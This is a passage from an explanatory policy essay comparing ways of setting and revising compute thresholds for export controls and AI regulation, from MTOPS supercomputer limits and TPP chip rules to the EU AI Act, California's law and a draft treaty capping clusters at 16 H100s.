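| Fixed number | California's 10²⁶ FLOP | High | Worsens with time | Low | For hardware limits, grows with time |
| Scheduled review | Yearly review of the MTOPS limit | High | Good if reviewers study the risk | Low between reviews | Low if reviews happen |
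| Tied to mass-market machines | Sandia's sales index | Medium | Poor | Medium | Very low |
| Tied to the frontier | A rank on the TOP500 list | High | Good for new dangers only | Medium | Very low |
| Several metrics together | TPP and memory bandwidth | High | Better than one metric | Medium to high | Depends on how they combine |
| Intended use | "Designed or marketed" for data centres | Low | Fair for training, poor for running models | Low | Very low |
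| Total per cluster | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Low | Good for training | Medium | Very low |
| Direct tests | Evaluations of AI models | Low | Best | Medium | Low |

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and discussed using an index instead. Sandia National Laboratory later devised a plan for such an index, which GAO describes. Every six months, the Commerce Department would determine which American processors had entered mass production. The limit would be a multiple of the performance of one such chip. A company could also free a new computer from controls by first selling, say, 100 or 500 units in the United States.

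An index like this protects ordinary buyers almost automatically, but it follows the market regardless of danger, as one official objected to GAO. For example, the RTX 5070, the most common card in Valve's November survey, has a TPP of 1,976. A limit of four times that, about 7,900, would exempt the RTX 5090 but also the A100, the data-centre chip that the 2022 rules were evidently written to stop.

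The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which was never enforced, would have let companies export the weights of any private model less powerful than the best openly published one. Its threshold would therefore have risen as better models were openly published. This is the 1995 floor applied to software, since nobody can control a model that anyone can download.

A limit tied to the frontier has a different weakness, in that it rises even when the danger from older computers stays the same. GAO's experts suggested requiring a license for any computer fast enough to rank among the world's top 500, or top 100. The list is public, and one new chip doesn't change it much. But an engineer could still design the same weapon on last decade's fastest computer after it dropped off the list and no longer needed a license. A limit of this kind works best for tracking new abilities as they appear, which is roughly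 the purpose of the EU's threshold for AI models.

How well a rule with several metrics works depends on whether a chip must exceed all of the thresholds or any one. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips with both high TPP and fast links, so NVIDIA only had to slow the links to avoid the rule. If exceeding any one threshold is enough, the rule is harder to evade, but it starts to cover consumer machines as soon as the first threshold goes out of date. The table of lifetimes shows that either TPP or bandwidth could go out of date first, so a regulator would have to watch both.

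A rule based on intended use never goes out of date, because it contains no number. It protects gaming cards the most, but it is also the easiest rule to get around. Workshops in China have moved RTX 4090 chips onto boards that fit in servers, even though Nvidia marketed the card for gaming.

Limiting the total performance of each cluster fixes the problem that defeated the MTOPS limits, because buyers can no longer stay under the limit by linking more machines. It also doesn't affect home users. But officials have to know who owns or rents the machines, and a customer can split an order between companies. GAO's experts also considered attaching monitoring devices to exported computers. Government officials warned that owners could tamper with the devices, and that even a working device wouldn't show what a computer was being used for.

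Direct tests come closest to measuring the actual risk. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 1999 the Cox Committee recommended testing computers before export, including for their potential use in clusters. The Commerce Department's technical advisers considered using Linpack scores, but a score changes with the operating system, and industry representatives expected designers to get around any benchmark. Testers can assess an AI model only after training, so Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold as a first filter.

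For consumer hardware, the best main rule seems to be a threshold on a cluster's total performance, along with a limit on single chips based on more than one metric. Both still contain numbers, so somebody has to keep them up to date.

### Who can change the number

| Rule | Who can change it | Timetable | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | None | None |
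| California, 10²⁶ FLOP | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Advice every year, first due by January 1, 2027 | None |
| US export limits for whole computers | The president or the Commerce Department | None | 5 increases from 1996 to 2002, 7 from 2006 to 2024 |
| US export limits for AI chips | The Commerce Department | None | New measures in 2023 and 2026 |

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add other benchmarks and indicators. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. This is much faster than passing a new law, but the Commission has no deadline for reviewing the thresholds.

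California has a timetable for reviewing its threshold, but its Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The law requires the department to consider whether developers can determine before training if the rules will apply to them, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These sensible criteria favor keeping a threshold based on training compute.

The American export limits show that a threshold can go out of date even when the government has the power to revise it. In January 1990 the Commerce Department proposed to review its definition of a supercomputer every year. The United States and Japan agreed on 195 MTOPS in June 1991, and that limit stood until February 1994. In early 1993 a Silicon Graphics employee told President Clinton, who was visiting the company, that its workstations exceeded the limit.

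Later the problem was the six-month wait that Congress had required since 1997 before the notice level could rise. In a February 2000 briefing collected in FAS's *Export Control News*, a White House spokesman complained of "going back to the drawing board" every six months. Clinton wanted to cut the wait to one month, but Congress cut it to 60 days that October.

Quicker revisions were not better justified. A review can keep a threshold up to date with the market without considering the threshold's purpose. The 1998 study listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and 47 of them needed between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the August 2000 increase opened to civilian buyers. The president's report to Congress mentioned only 22 uses and didn't assess the effect of any of them on national security.

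The APP limit has risen 93-fold since 2006, doubling about every two and three-quarter years. The Commerce Department has added performance density, memory bandwidth and cluster totals to its rules for AI chips, but the 4,800 TPP limit that applies to gaming cards has not changed since October 2022. The old limit is less burdensome because NVIDIA can comply by slowing only a card's AI arithmetic, as it did with the RTX 5090D.

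### A limit counted in H100s

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty with far lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. It would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility.

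By TPP, 16 H100s come to about 253,000, a forty-seventh of the American limit on rented computing. Newer hardware reaches it quickly:

| Hardware | H100-equivalents each, by TPP | Number needed to exceed 16 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 38 |
| H100 | 1 | 17 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 8 |
| GB300 | 3.8 | 5 |

At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in 18 days but would need five years for 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster could therefore secretly complete a training run that is subject to supervision, but could hardly complete a banned one. The threshold is also well above what individuals own today. If performance doubles every 2.5 years, a single gaming card would reach it in about 13 years, and a home computer with four cards in about eight.

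The most obvious objection is that the treaty would burden many university departments and small companies that do nothing close to the frontier, since one standard server with eight B200s exceeds the threshold. Monitoring them would cost money and expose private work to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so most hobbyists would not be covered for now, but the price of that much computing should fall.

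Such a low limit would also be hard to enforce, because companies have already sold millions of AI chips and a few dozen are easy to hide. If gaming cards count, a buyer could also collect 38 of them from ordinary shops. By the reasoning of the 1995 study, the limit may already be below the floor. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but it would allow more dangerous training if better algorithms keep reducing the computing required.

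The proposed treaty is meant to slow the change by monitoring chip production and restricting research into more efficient training methods, so that the floor stops rising and the ceiling stops falling. In principle, this is the only design that would let a fixed number last. It is also by far the most intrusive, because it is harder for inspectors to tell whether a researcher has found a better algorithm than to count the chips in a building.
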